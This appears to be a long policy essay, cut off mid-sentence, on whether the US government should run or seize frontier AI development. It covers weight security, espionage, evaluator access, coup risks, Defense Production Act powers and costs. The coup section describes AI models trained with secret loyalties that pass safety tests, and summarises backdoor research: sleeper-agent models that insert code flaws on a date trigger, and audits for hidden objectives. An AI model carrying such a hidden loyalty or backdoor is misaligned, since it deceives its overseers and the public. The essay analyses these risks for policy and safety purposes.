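Most work on protecting model weights from theft uses a scale from the report *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The scale has five levels of protection, each defined by the strongest attacker it should defeat. RAND, a policy research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the report, including security staff from AI companies and national security agencies.

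| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
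| 5 | The most capable agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND focused on weights because anyone who steals them avoids nearly all the cost of building the model. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets because the files are very large and few employees need to read them directly.

Since 2024, attention has moved to the top level. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It published a first draft of a standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would keep the weights in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave. At one megabit per second, for example, a two-terabyte model would take about six months to extract, so a hacker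 who had beaten every other defence would still have to go unnoticed for that long.

Companies may need government help to reach the top level, mainly with vetting staff. The draft includes five tiers of vetting. Thiergart and colleagues call these the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances, but are unsure whether they are enough. A company can interview an applicant's friends, but it can't search intelligence files, and US law stops most private employers from using lie detectors. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. A government could provide any of these while leaving the company in private hands.

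Other weaknesses would affect a state project just as much. Today's AI chips lack some of the protections in the draft, and manufacturers need years to add them. Nobody can reliably detect training data that an enemy has poisoned. A government that opened a secure site next year would have to buy the same chips and use much of the same data.

Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't fix AI security. A company that loses a model bears only part of the harm a thief could do with it. The best protection would also lose the company customers, because it can't serve them online from a network with no outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues expect this loss of customers to matter less as models become more valuable for doing AI research than for answering customers. But the companies still depend on customers, so for now few would isolate their best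 models unless forced or paid to.

### Gladstone's claim that spies are already inside

Harris and Harris (2025), of the consultancy Gladstone AI, write in *America's Superintelligence Project* that all the American frontier developers are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies inside them or access to their systems. For the report, they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and AI researchers. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab".

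This evidence is hard to weigh because most of the witnesses are anonymous and Harris and Harris redacted parts of their report. None of the public cases they cite shows that anyone stole a leading model's weights. In those cases, a former Google engineer took trade secrets, Chinese hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' cloud data, and others sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff. A former OpenAI researcher said the company knew China had probably got in, but added that he was guessing about the company's thinking.

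The claim is still plausible, given how much China spies and how poor the companies' defences were. But a spy somewhere in each company would do much less damage than regular copying of its best models. The performance of Chinese models can't settle the matter either, because a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to hide its use.

Some of Gladstone's findings also count against a hurried state project. Data centres rely on Chinese components, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a government site could contain compromised hardware from its first day. Harris and Harris want officials to start by regularly briefing the companies on threats.

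### One target or several

Merging the companies would give spies fewer targets. Suppose each of three companies has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A merged project would be safer from theft if its own annual chance were below 27%.

But Forethought points out that one large project might attract more serious attacks before its defences were ready. The government could also protect all three companies without merging them, or make them protect themselves. If that cut each company's risk to 3%, the combined risk would fall to about 9%, and a merger would improve security only if the merged project's risk were lower than that. Forethought thinks a merger would be more useful against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a hard target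 and would have a stronger motive to do so.

The Manhattan Project was tightly guarded, but the Soviet Union stole secrets from it several times, and Soviet intelligence knew about the bomb before Vice-President Truman did. The Army censored the mail at Los Alamos and told most workers only what their own jobs required. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, still gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. British security officers had cleared Fuchs despite knowing of reports that he was a communist, and the Americans relied on that clearance. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, separately offered the Soviets information.

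The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American one. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. A stolen AI model could save a rival more time, because it is ready to use.

Fuchs and Hall did not spy mainly for money. Fuchs was a committed communist, and Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. A state-run AI project would be trying to create a monopoly on superintelligence, and a researcher who feared that might reason as Hall did. These cases don't prove that private companies would have kept the bomb secret for longer, since there are no public results from a comparable spying effort against a company.

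### Ideas and the people who have them

Spies may not need a model's weights if they can steal the techniques that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how to protect these techniques, which are harder to guard than weights because they are scattered across code, messages and people's memories. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given language-model performance about every eight months. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. At the eight-month pace, a tenfold gain equals about 27 months of progress. Limiting how fast data leaves a building would not stop someone from passing on such an idea in conversation.

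Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing up the knowledge so that few people understand the whole system. At the highest levels, researchers might also have to accept limits on travel, remote work and whom they talk to. This makes theft harder but also makes mistakes harder to find.

Withholding information nearly caused an accident in the Manhattan Project. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, the Army had not told staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge that water greatly reduces the amount of uranium needed to start a chain reaction. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos saw the danger in how they were handling uranium solutions. Feynman then had to insist that the staff learn the physics so that they could make the plant safe. In a divided AI project, one team might likewise see a model behave strangely without knowing that another team had just changed the model's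 training.

Vetting would also deprive the project of researchers. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier companies were born abroad, and that many are Chinese nationals. The United States normally gives security clearances only to citizens, so a secret project would have to make exceptions or do without many of them. Some might then work for a rival. In 1950 American officials withdrew the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's clearance because they suspected him of communism. He left for China five years later and led its missile programme.

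### Evaluators inside the companies

Private companies keep many secrets, but they have started to share some with outsiders. OpenAI has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

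Six METR employees have company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can make them remove certain sensitive details (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

Those removals can be large. In August, before Anthropic announced the new access, METR began an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence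 METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's account of what that evidence showed.

METR can also disagree with Anthropic in public, and has done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A classified review board might reach the same conclusion about a state project but be unable to tell anyone outside the government.

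OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor publishes independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and SE Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic gave details of the access, but the objection about authority still applies. Congress could address this objection by giving evaluators a legal right of access, as the FRONTIER Act would. It could include the same right in the law creating a state-run project, provided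 that enough independent experts could get clearances.

Giving outsiders access also gives spies another way in. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems earlier that year. In March, someone stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

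### Classified tests

The June executive order's classified hacking tests started an argument about secrecy within government. Dean Ball complained that if the standards stay secret, a company could fail without learning why, and the public could not tell whether its model was dangerous or the company had annoyed the White House.

There are good reasons to keep parts of such a test secret. A realistic test might include unfixed software flaws, which criminals could exploit if it were published. A developer that had seen the questions could also train its model to score just below the level that brings government attention. But secrecy also protects bad tests, because outsiders can do little to improve a test they can't see. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* had criticised official testing even before the order.

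The history of encryption offers precedents for both secrecy and outside scrutiny. In the 1970s the National Security Agency helped to shape a national encryption standard and kept its reasons secret. Critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, academics published a new method of attack and found that the design resisted it unusually well, so the agency's secret knowledge had apparently helped. But the agency had also favoured a short key, and in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine that found a key in less than three days. The government chose the next standard through a public contest in which cryptographers tried to break each other's entries.

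Officials could similarly keep the questions in AI tests secret but publish what each test measures, the score that leads to action and how each model did. If a company disputed its result, security-cleared experts from outside the agency could repeat the test.

### What to publish and what to hide

Cryptographers publish their methods and hide only the keys. Much of AI safety can follow the same rule. A project has good reason to hide its weights, its security layout, working cyberattacks and anything that would help someone make a biological weapon. It should also hide a newly discovered jailbreak until the developers have had time to fix it.

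Research on whether a model is deceiving its developers, or would resist an order to stop, needs to be open. Nobody can yet answer either question reliably, and the person who finds the flaw in a promising method may work at a university or for a competitor. Research on detecting poisoned training data needs to be open for the same reason. Even people who design defences against spies can benefit from publishing, and Thiergart and colleagues released their draft partly to invite criticism.

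Some research is hard to place on either side. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began largely as safety research, then helped turn chatbots into a huge business. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's study is similar, because publishing data on how AI speeds up research could warn the public but also help a rival catch up. A few trusted outsiders could examine such material and publish only their conclusions, as METR does now. A state-run project could copy this arrangement. But a president racing China would have a strong motive to classify the fact that the project had ignored its evaluators' warnings, so the evaluators would need a legal right to say so publicly.

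## Who would hold the power

An evaluator's legal right to speak is useful only if a court can enforce it against the people running the project. Those people would be harder to restrain if AI could do most of the project's work, because they would no longer depend on staff who might refuse orders. Supporters of a state-run project mostly fear a chief executive in that position, while opponents mostly fear a president.

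A chief executive has no army and must obey the courts, so anyone trying to seize a country from inside a company would first have to acquire armed force. A president already commands the armed forces but can't be sure that soldiers and officials would carry out an unlawful order. Voters and Congress can also remove a president, while the public has no vote on who runs OpenAI. Ben Thompson expects the state to crush any company that becomes a rival power, but officials would have to notice the danger in time.

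### How a merger concentrates power

Forethought describes three ways merging Western AI developers into one project would concentrate power. The most obvious is that the project would have no Western rivals. It would also control the resources now split among several companies. Finally, fewer outsiders would have both the motive to expose abuse and the necessary skill, which even motivated outsiders such as newspapers rarely have.

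The public would also have less access to advanced AI. Competing companies sell their best models soon and fairly cheaply because a rival will if they don't, while a single project could keep its best model to itself. A government that could plan its policies and campaigns with an AI far better than anything available to the opposition would be a much more serious problem than people missing out on a better chatbot.

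Finally, the project would be closer to the executive than competing companies would be. Any frontier developer will probably work with the US government, but the president has limited time. A single project would get all the time that several companies would otherwise share. It would also gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

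Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger is "probably net bad", mainly because of this concentration of power. It says nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good.

The answer depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of a resulting catastrophe below 10%, lower than many other researchers do. Suppose a merger would cut that chance by a quarter but add five percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger would remove two points of risk if the original chance of catastrophe were 8%, which is less than the five it adds, but ten points if the chance were 40%. Someone more worried about losing control could reasonably favour a merger, but only if it made AI safer, which Forethought doubts.

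### Three routes to a coup

Coups normally need many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It describes three dangers.

First, a leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. A president might order the army to build robots that obey the commander-in-chief, and present this as a way to keep the military under civilian control. Once the robots outnumbered the soldiers, the president would not need to persuade any general to break the law.

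An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, meaning hidden instructions to serve one person. The head of an AI company might arrange for a model to be trained to pass every safety test and behave normally until that person ordered it to do otherwise. The army would then buy the model without knowing whom it served. If the company used the model to build its successors, the model could give them the same loyalty, so tampering with one model could affect many later systems.

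Hubinger and colleagues produced a simple version of such hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Auditors may still be able to detect it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth did not; it could only use the model as an ordinary customer would. Outside auditors may therefore need to examine a model's internal workings and training data. Even then, a loyalty that its makers had hidden carefully could be much harder to find.

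The remaining danger is exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in areas such as hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy. A company could keep its best model for internal use, or a few officials could use a model hidden from the rest of the government. Either group might build up power for months before doing anything that looked like a coup.

| Route | Head of an AI company | Head of state |
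|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI replaces soldiers and officials | Difficult without control of an army or government | Open |
| Secret loyalties | Open, through control of training | Needs help from inside a developer, or control of a state-run project |
| Exclusive access | Open | Open, through a state project or a secret arrangement |

A state-run project could give the same small group all three routes to power. The president would command the armed forces that AI was replacing, the project's managers would control training, and no domestic rival would have an equally good model. Under private ownership, a president and a chief executive would have to conspire, and other companies might detect what they had done.

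Private ownership does much less to block the first route. A president who wanted obedient AI for the army could buy it openly, and if one company refused, another might agree. When Anthropic insisted on limits on military use, the Pentagon found another supplier within hours. Congress could make this harder by requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders, but it would have to do so before the army depended on it.

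### Nuclear weapons as a test of the constitution

Aschenbrenner's case for trusting the state relies partly on its record with nuclear weapons. In Situational Awareness, he writes that only one chain of command and set of institutions "has proven itself up to this task". No president has used nuclear weapons to stay in office, and none has used them in war since 1945. But these institutions had little control over how the government built the bomb.

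In 1943 investigators working for Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an inquiry into waste in military spending, began asking about the plutonium plant at Hanford. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asked Truman to drop the matter, and he did. In 1944 Stimson and his colleagues told three leaders of the House and four senators about the bomb, and the seven helped to get money for it through Congress without telling other members what it was for. When Truman became vice-president in January 1945, he still knew almost nothing about the bomb. He received his first full briefing on 25 April, 13 days after Roosevelt's death made him president and just over three months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

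Congressional oversight therefore depended on a few legislators chosen by the department they were supposed to check. Congress asserted itself only after the war, when it put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy and created a joint committee to oversee it. It could still do so because the atomic bomb gave nobody in Washington a way to ignore Congress. A similar delay could be more dangerous with superintelligence, which might give the people controlling it that power.

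Aschenbrenner acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. He also thinks a coalition of democracies could provide checks and balances, and offers the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a possible model. In that secret pact, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent, which Britain gave before the bombing of Hiroshima.

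The British veto did not last. Congress, unaware of the agreement, ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946. Some senators were appalled to learn of the veto in 1947, and Britain gave it up in January 1948, when it badly needed American economic aid. An ally's veto over superintelligence might be just as fragile if the United States controlled the data centres.

Nuclear weapons are also a poor test of whether the constitution could prevent a coup. A president can't use one to arrest a judge, monitor the opposition or count votes. Launching one also requires crews, who might refuse the order. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or the Secretary of State before carrying out a nuclear launch order, though he had no clear legal authority to do so. This precaution depended on officers being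 willing to delay a president's order, and AI systems might replace those officers.

Aschenbrenner fears that with superintelligence, a chief executive would no longer need the company's staff. Part of his case for trusting the state is that generals would refuse to obey illegal orders, but if he is right about chief executives, a president might no longer need generals either.

### What company governance has withstood

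OpenAI's board had unusual power in 2023. It belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business, and its legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. A law firm later concluded that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

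OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the staff accept its decision, so Aschenbrenner has good reason to say that this form of governance collapsed. But the staff's threat to leave also shows that a company's leaders still depend on their employees. In another dispute, the same threat could stop a chief executive from doing something dangerous, though it would be much weaker once AI did most of the research.

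Outside authorities later had more success. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. When the restructuring took effect that October, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general could make OpenAI take its legal commitments seriously, but they could not judge whether an AI model was safe.

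Anthropic's trust, which the founders and employees may be able to overrule, hasn't yet faced a comparable public test. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so other investors can't remove him. Nick Bostrom's plan to sell AI shares around the world would not solve this problem if founders kept most of the votes.

Company governance has been weakest when a board has tried to restrain a popular chief executive by itself. The state attorneys general were more effective because they could take OpenAI to court and did not need the staff's approval. This supports private ownership under government authority more than either unregulated companies or a government-run project. No comparable authority outside the federal government could restrain a project that the government ran itself.

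### Whom the public trusts

Americans tend to distrust both companies and the government on AI. In a February survey of 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). About six in ten were not confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The two questions were about different tasks, so the results don't show that people trust companies more.

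By September, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The poll also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The larger group presumably includes people worried about terrorists and criminals as well as people worried about presidents and chief executives.

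In polls, whether people side with companies or the government depends on the dispute. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 49% said the government should generally have the final say in disagreements over AI safety, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. But ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a February survey by a technology think tank, found that 53% favoured letting companies forbid uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% would require companies to give the military full access.

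These results are easier to reconcile if people want the government and the companies each to have a veto. The public leaned towards the government when it might stop an unsafe model, and towards the companies when they might refuse a military use. A state-run project would remove the companies' veto, while an unregulated market would remove the government's.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a RAND survey by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half preferred a partnership, either between several countries or between the government and companies, to the US government or private firms alone. People more worried about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private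 firms.

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but people may also have chosen it because they distrusted every option. The answers also date from March and April 2025, before the government's disputes with Anthropic.

Voters' fear of the technology industry has grown. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% called big technology companies a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% said the opposite. In 2019 the figures were 35% and 58%. But when another poll asked who should oversee AI, only 11% chose the president, while 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress, Fox News reported.

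Support for giving the public shares in AI companies seems to depend little on who proposes it. Verasight described Senator Sanders's plan to half its sample without naming him, and 69% of that half favoured it. Support was 64% among those who heard his name, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### What would enforce the safeguards

If several companies keep building frontier AI, the main danger is that one pulls far ahead. Forethought suggests that outsiders supervise how the leader trains and uses its models, and that the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for improvements in method) as its best one.

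This last rule would limit how far ahead the leader could get. If effective computing power grew tenfold each year, rivals could always buy a model equivalent to the leader's from a year earlier. If AI began improving itself and the same growth took a month, they would be only a month behind, but the leader would still have ten times their effective computing power, which might be enough to overpower them. Selling the weights to more companies would also give spies more places to steal them from.

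A single project would need different limits. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, which would restore some public access. The law could restrict the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians. A narrower project might do only the first stage of training and the safety testing, and would have to give several private companies access to models nearly as good as the best available.

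Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards against coups that could apply to companies or the state. Developers would train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and independent experts would check models for secret loyalties. Several institutions would have access to the most advanced models, so no small group could use them alone. The government would buy AI for its most important systems from several suppliers, so that one tampered model could not control them all. A single national project would make this last safeguard almost impossible.

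All these rules need someone able to enforce them. Forethought has seen no convincing account of what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. Competing companies share their technology because they would lose business if they didn't, whereas a single project would share it only because the law required it, and its leaders could lobby to change the law or disobey it.

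Competition stops providing this protection if one company gets far enough ahead. The government could still send in the police or cut off the company's electricity, as long as the company's AI was not yet strong enough to prevent it. If a state-run project got equally far ahead, the government would be using the project it was supposed to restrain. Congress could refuse to fund the project, but it might have enough chips and money to carry on.

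The safeguards most likely to last are therefore those that people build into the technology before anyone has such a lead. An AI system that refused illegal orders could provide some of the protection that soldiers provide when they refuse them. But whoever can retrain the system can remove the refusal, so retraining would have to require approval from several people, each holding a key that none of them could replace alone. Some keyholders would have to be judges or members of Congress, because the arrangement would offer little protection against a president who could dismiss them all. These judges and members would need their own technical staff to explain what they were approving.

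## Could a government take over an AI company?

A state-run project would need models, chips and researchers that private companies now have. The US government could seize, buy or rent these resources, or try to build its own. Seizure raises the hardest legal questions, and the researchers might not stay.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act, which officials threatened to use against Anthropic in February, contains several powers that vary widely in strength. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats the priority order as the best established. It requires a company to fill the government's orders first for something it already sells. For an AI company, that would mean running the government's requests before other customers'. Agencies regularly use such orders to buy defence supplies, including software.

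Officials can also demand information. The Biden administration used this power to require AI companies to report their safety-test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

On paper, the Act goes further, letting the president make a company accept a contract it doesn't want and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions national defence requires. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but presidents have hardly used it since, so its limits are unclear. Allocating chips might achieve much of what a takeover would. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a national project could in effect ban outside training runs by taking up the computing power.

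According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), before using these powers the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting the need any other way would cause real hardship in the civilian market. Advanced chips might pass that test. An AI model is harder to call scarce when its developer can copy it and several rivals sell similar models.

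The Act probably doesn't let officials order a company to make a new product. Rozenshtein considers two demands the Pentagon might have made of Anthropic. The first was to provide Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits. The Pentagon could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sold no such service. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording slightly favours the government here. The second demand was to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain tasks. The result would look much more like a new product, and companies can normally reject orders for things they don't supply. An order to retrain Claude might also violate the company's right to free speech, if courts treat training decisions as expression.

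A national project would require officials to direct years of research, which goes far beyond having one model retrained, and nothing in the Defense Production Act clearly authorizes that. The Act also doesn't let them take a company's shares. The original 1950 law allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953.

Most of the remaining powers are temporary too. They lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) put another extension into a stopgap funding bill. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September and funds the government until 11 December, so the extension probably ends then too.

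Congress may also narrow the Act. In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew it for five years but restrict compulsory orders to declared emergencies and disasters. The bill as introduced would also limit a president's control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, plus one extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A project lasting several years would need another legal basis.

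### The steel mills and the duty to pay

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents that power in 1947. In an influential opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the president defies Congress.

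The ruling would make it hard for a president to seize an AI company alone, even by citing a war, but it would not stop Congress from authorising a seizure. It also might not help a company much. The steel owners got their mills back within two months, and the mills were still valuable. In the same time, officials could copy an AI company's model weights and learn its methods, and a court could not easily undo that.

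A lawful seizure would still be expensive, because the Constitution requires "just compensation", normally the market price. The government can't avoid this by promising to return the company later. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as rent. An AI company that spent two years on secret military work would lose nearly all of its customers, and the government could have to compensate it for that loss.

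Closing a business can cost the government much less than taking it. In 1942 officials shut down gold mines so that the miners would mine metals the war effort needed. The owners sued for compensation, but in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing because it had not taken the mines for itself. If Congress banned private frontier AI development, some researchers and chips might move to a national project, and the government might owe the companies little. But a court might treat a ban meant to supply a state competitor differently from one meant to protect the public.

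Congress could settle many of these questions in advance by specifying when a takeover may begin, who runs the company and how much the owners receive. When President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, Congress set the owners' yearly rent at their average operating income over the previous three years. The owners got their railways back in 1920. That formula would not work for Anthropic, because its investors are paying for profits they expect in the future.

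### The price of a national project

The atomic bomb and the Apollo moon landings each cost about 0.4% of US national output in their most expensive year. With output now at roughly $32 trillion, the same share would be about $128 billion. The table compares this amount with the two most valuable independent AI developers, using their November valuations and Anthropic's third-quarter spending.

| | Amount | Share of one year's US output |
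|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year, at today's output | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's running costs for a year | $70 billion | 0.2% |
| Buying Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | 4.7% |
| Buying Anthropic and OpenAI | $2.75 trillion | 8.6% |

A government willing to make an Apollo-sized effort could therefore afford to run a frontier developer, but buying one would cost far more. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or 0.9% of output in 1944. Anthropic's shares alone would cost about five times as much relative to the economy. Most of that money would go to shareholders and add no chips or researchers.

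A government that bought Anthropic would also inherit its $895 billion of spending commitments, which would use up seven years of an Apollo-sized budget. It could cancel some contracts, but the project would then have less computing power.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a national project on the scale of Apollo could, by the end of 2027, train a model with about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, roughly two years ahead of the trend at the time. The estimate assumed that the government could concentrate the country's chips on one project. Private spending has since grown so much that an Apollo-sized budget would buy a smaller advantage today, unless the government took chips from other users.

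The government would have to pay much more for Anthropic now than when Hegseth threatened the company in February. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described it then as a $380 billion company. Nine months later the price was four times as high. The Pentagon's latest request for all Defense Production Act spending was $30.4 billion, or 2% of Anthropic's new value. Further threats might push the share price down, but courts usually try to stop the government from profiting from a fall in price caused by its own plan to take the property.

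Officials could save money by taking only a copy of a model, but jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* calls the result "a depreciating asset", because competitors would have something better within about three months. To stay ahead, the government would need the people who can build the next model.

### Whether the researchers would stay

Jhallard, who spent a few years doing technical work at a frontier developer, thinks coercion could destroy what the government wanted to control. A steel mill follows a known recipe, but AI researchers often can't explain why one training run goes better than another. They have learned much of what they know through experience and never written it down. According to jhallard, a handful of specific people can determine whether a company leads the field or is in the middle of it.

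An AI company's researchers can easily leave. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many leading researchers are rich enough not to need a job. In jhallard's invented scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove safeguards from a model. Staff stop working late, and three or four important researchers resign. Their colleagues lose time reorganising, investors become nervous, and customers gradually leave. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

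This is an informed opinion, and each step is plausible, but real departures have done less damage. Several senior OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021, and it became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, so valuable knowledge does move with people. But OpenAI stayed at the frontier, even after most of its original founders had also left. Chinese developers have come within months of the leaders without hiring their core teams, although learning from American models' answers probably helped. The necessary knowledge therefore can't all be held by a few hundred people.

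A wave of resignations would therefore probably delay a national project rather than end it. But a delay of about three months would use up the lead over open Chinese models that the takeover was meant to protect.

The Manhattan Project shows that scientists will join a secret state programme if they believe in it. Many left university posts for an isolated laboratory because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. But the Army had to bargain over its original plan to put the scientists in uniform, because the physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi objected. Los Alamos remained a civilian laboratory run by the University of California, and Bacher said he would resign the day it became military. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have quit for reasons of conscience, after he learned in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb project.

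Today's researchers have more alternatives and do not agree that there is an emergency. Meta paid tens of millions of dollars each to recruit some researchers from competitors, but jhallard wrote in early 2026 that the company had still not regained a leading position in AI. If Meta's experience is a fair guide, a government would do better to keep an existing team together than to hire its members one by one.

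Pay need not be the obstacle to staffing a government project. Giving 500 researchers $20 million a year each would cost $10 billion, about a seventh of Anthropic's current running costs. Civil-service salaries stop at around $200,000, but a project could employ people through a contractor, as Los Alamos did. Researchers' freedom to leave, which OpenAI's staff used as leverage in 2023, would be harder to replace. After a full merger, researchers would have no other American frontier developer to join, so anyone with doubts would have a strong reason to leave before it was complete.

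### A forecast from eleven people

Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy how likely a government-led project was. Participants gave private estimates, saw each other's reasoning and some historical data, discussed their disagreements during a three-hour workshop, and then estimated again.

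The question concerned the first AI system to make leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster. Participants had to assume that someone would develop it in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if officials decided when to start and stop development and also acquired the finished model. A company's project would therefore not count just because a regulator could halt its training run or an agency bought the model afterwards.

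On average, participants put the chance at 34%. They divided it among five routes:

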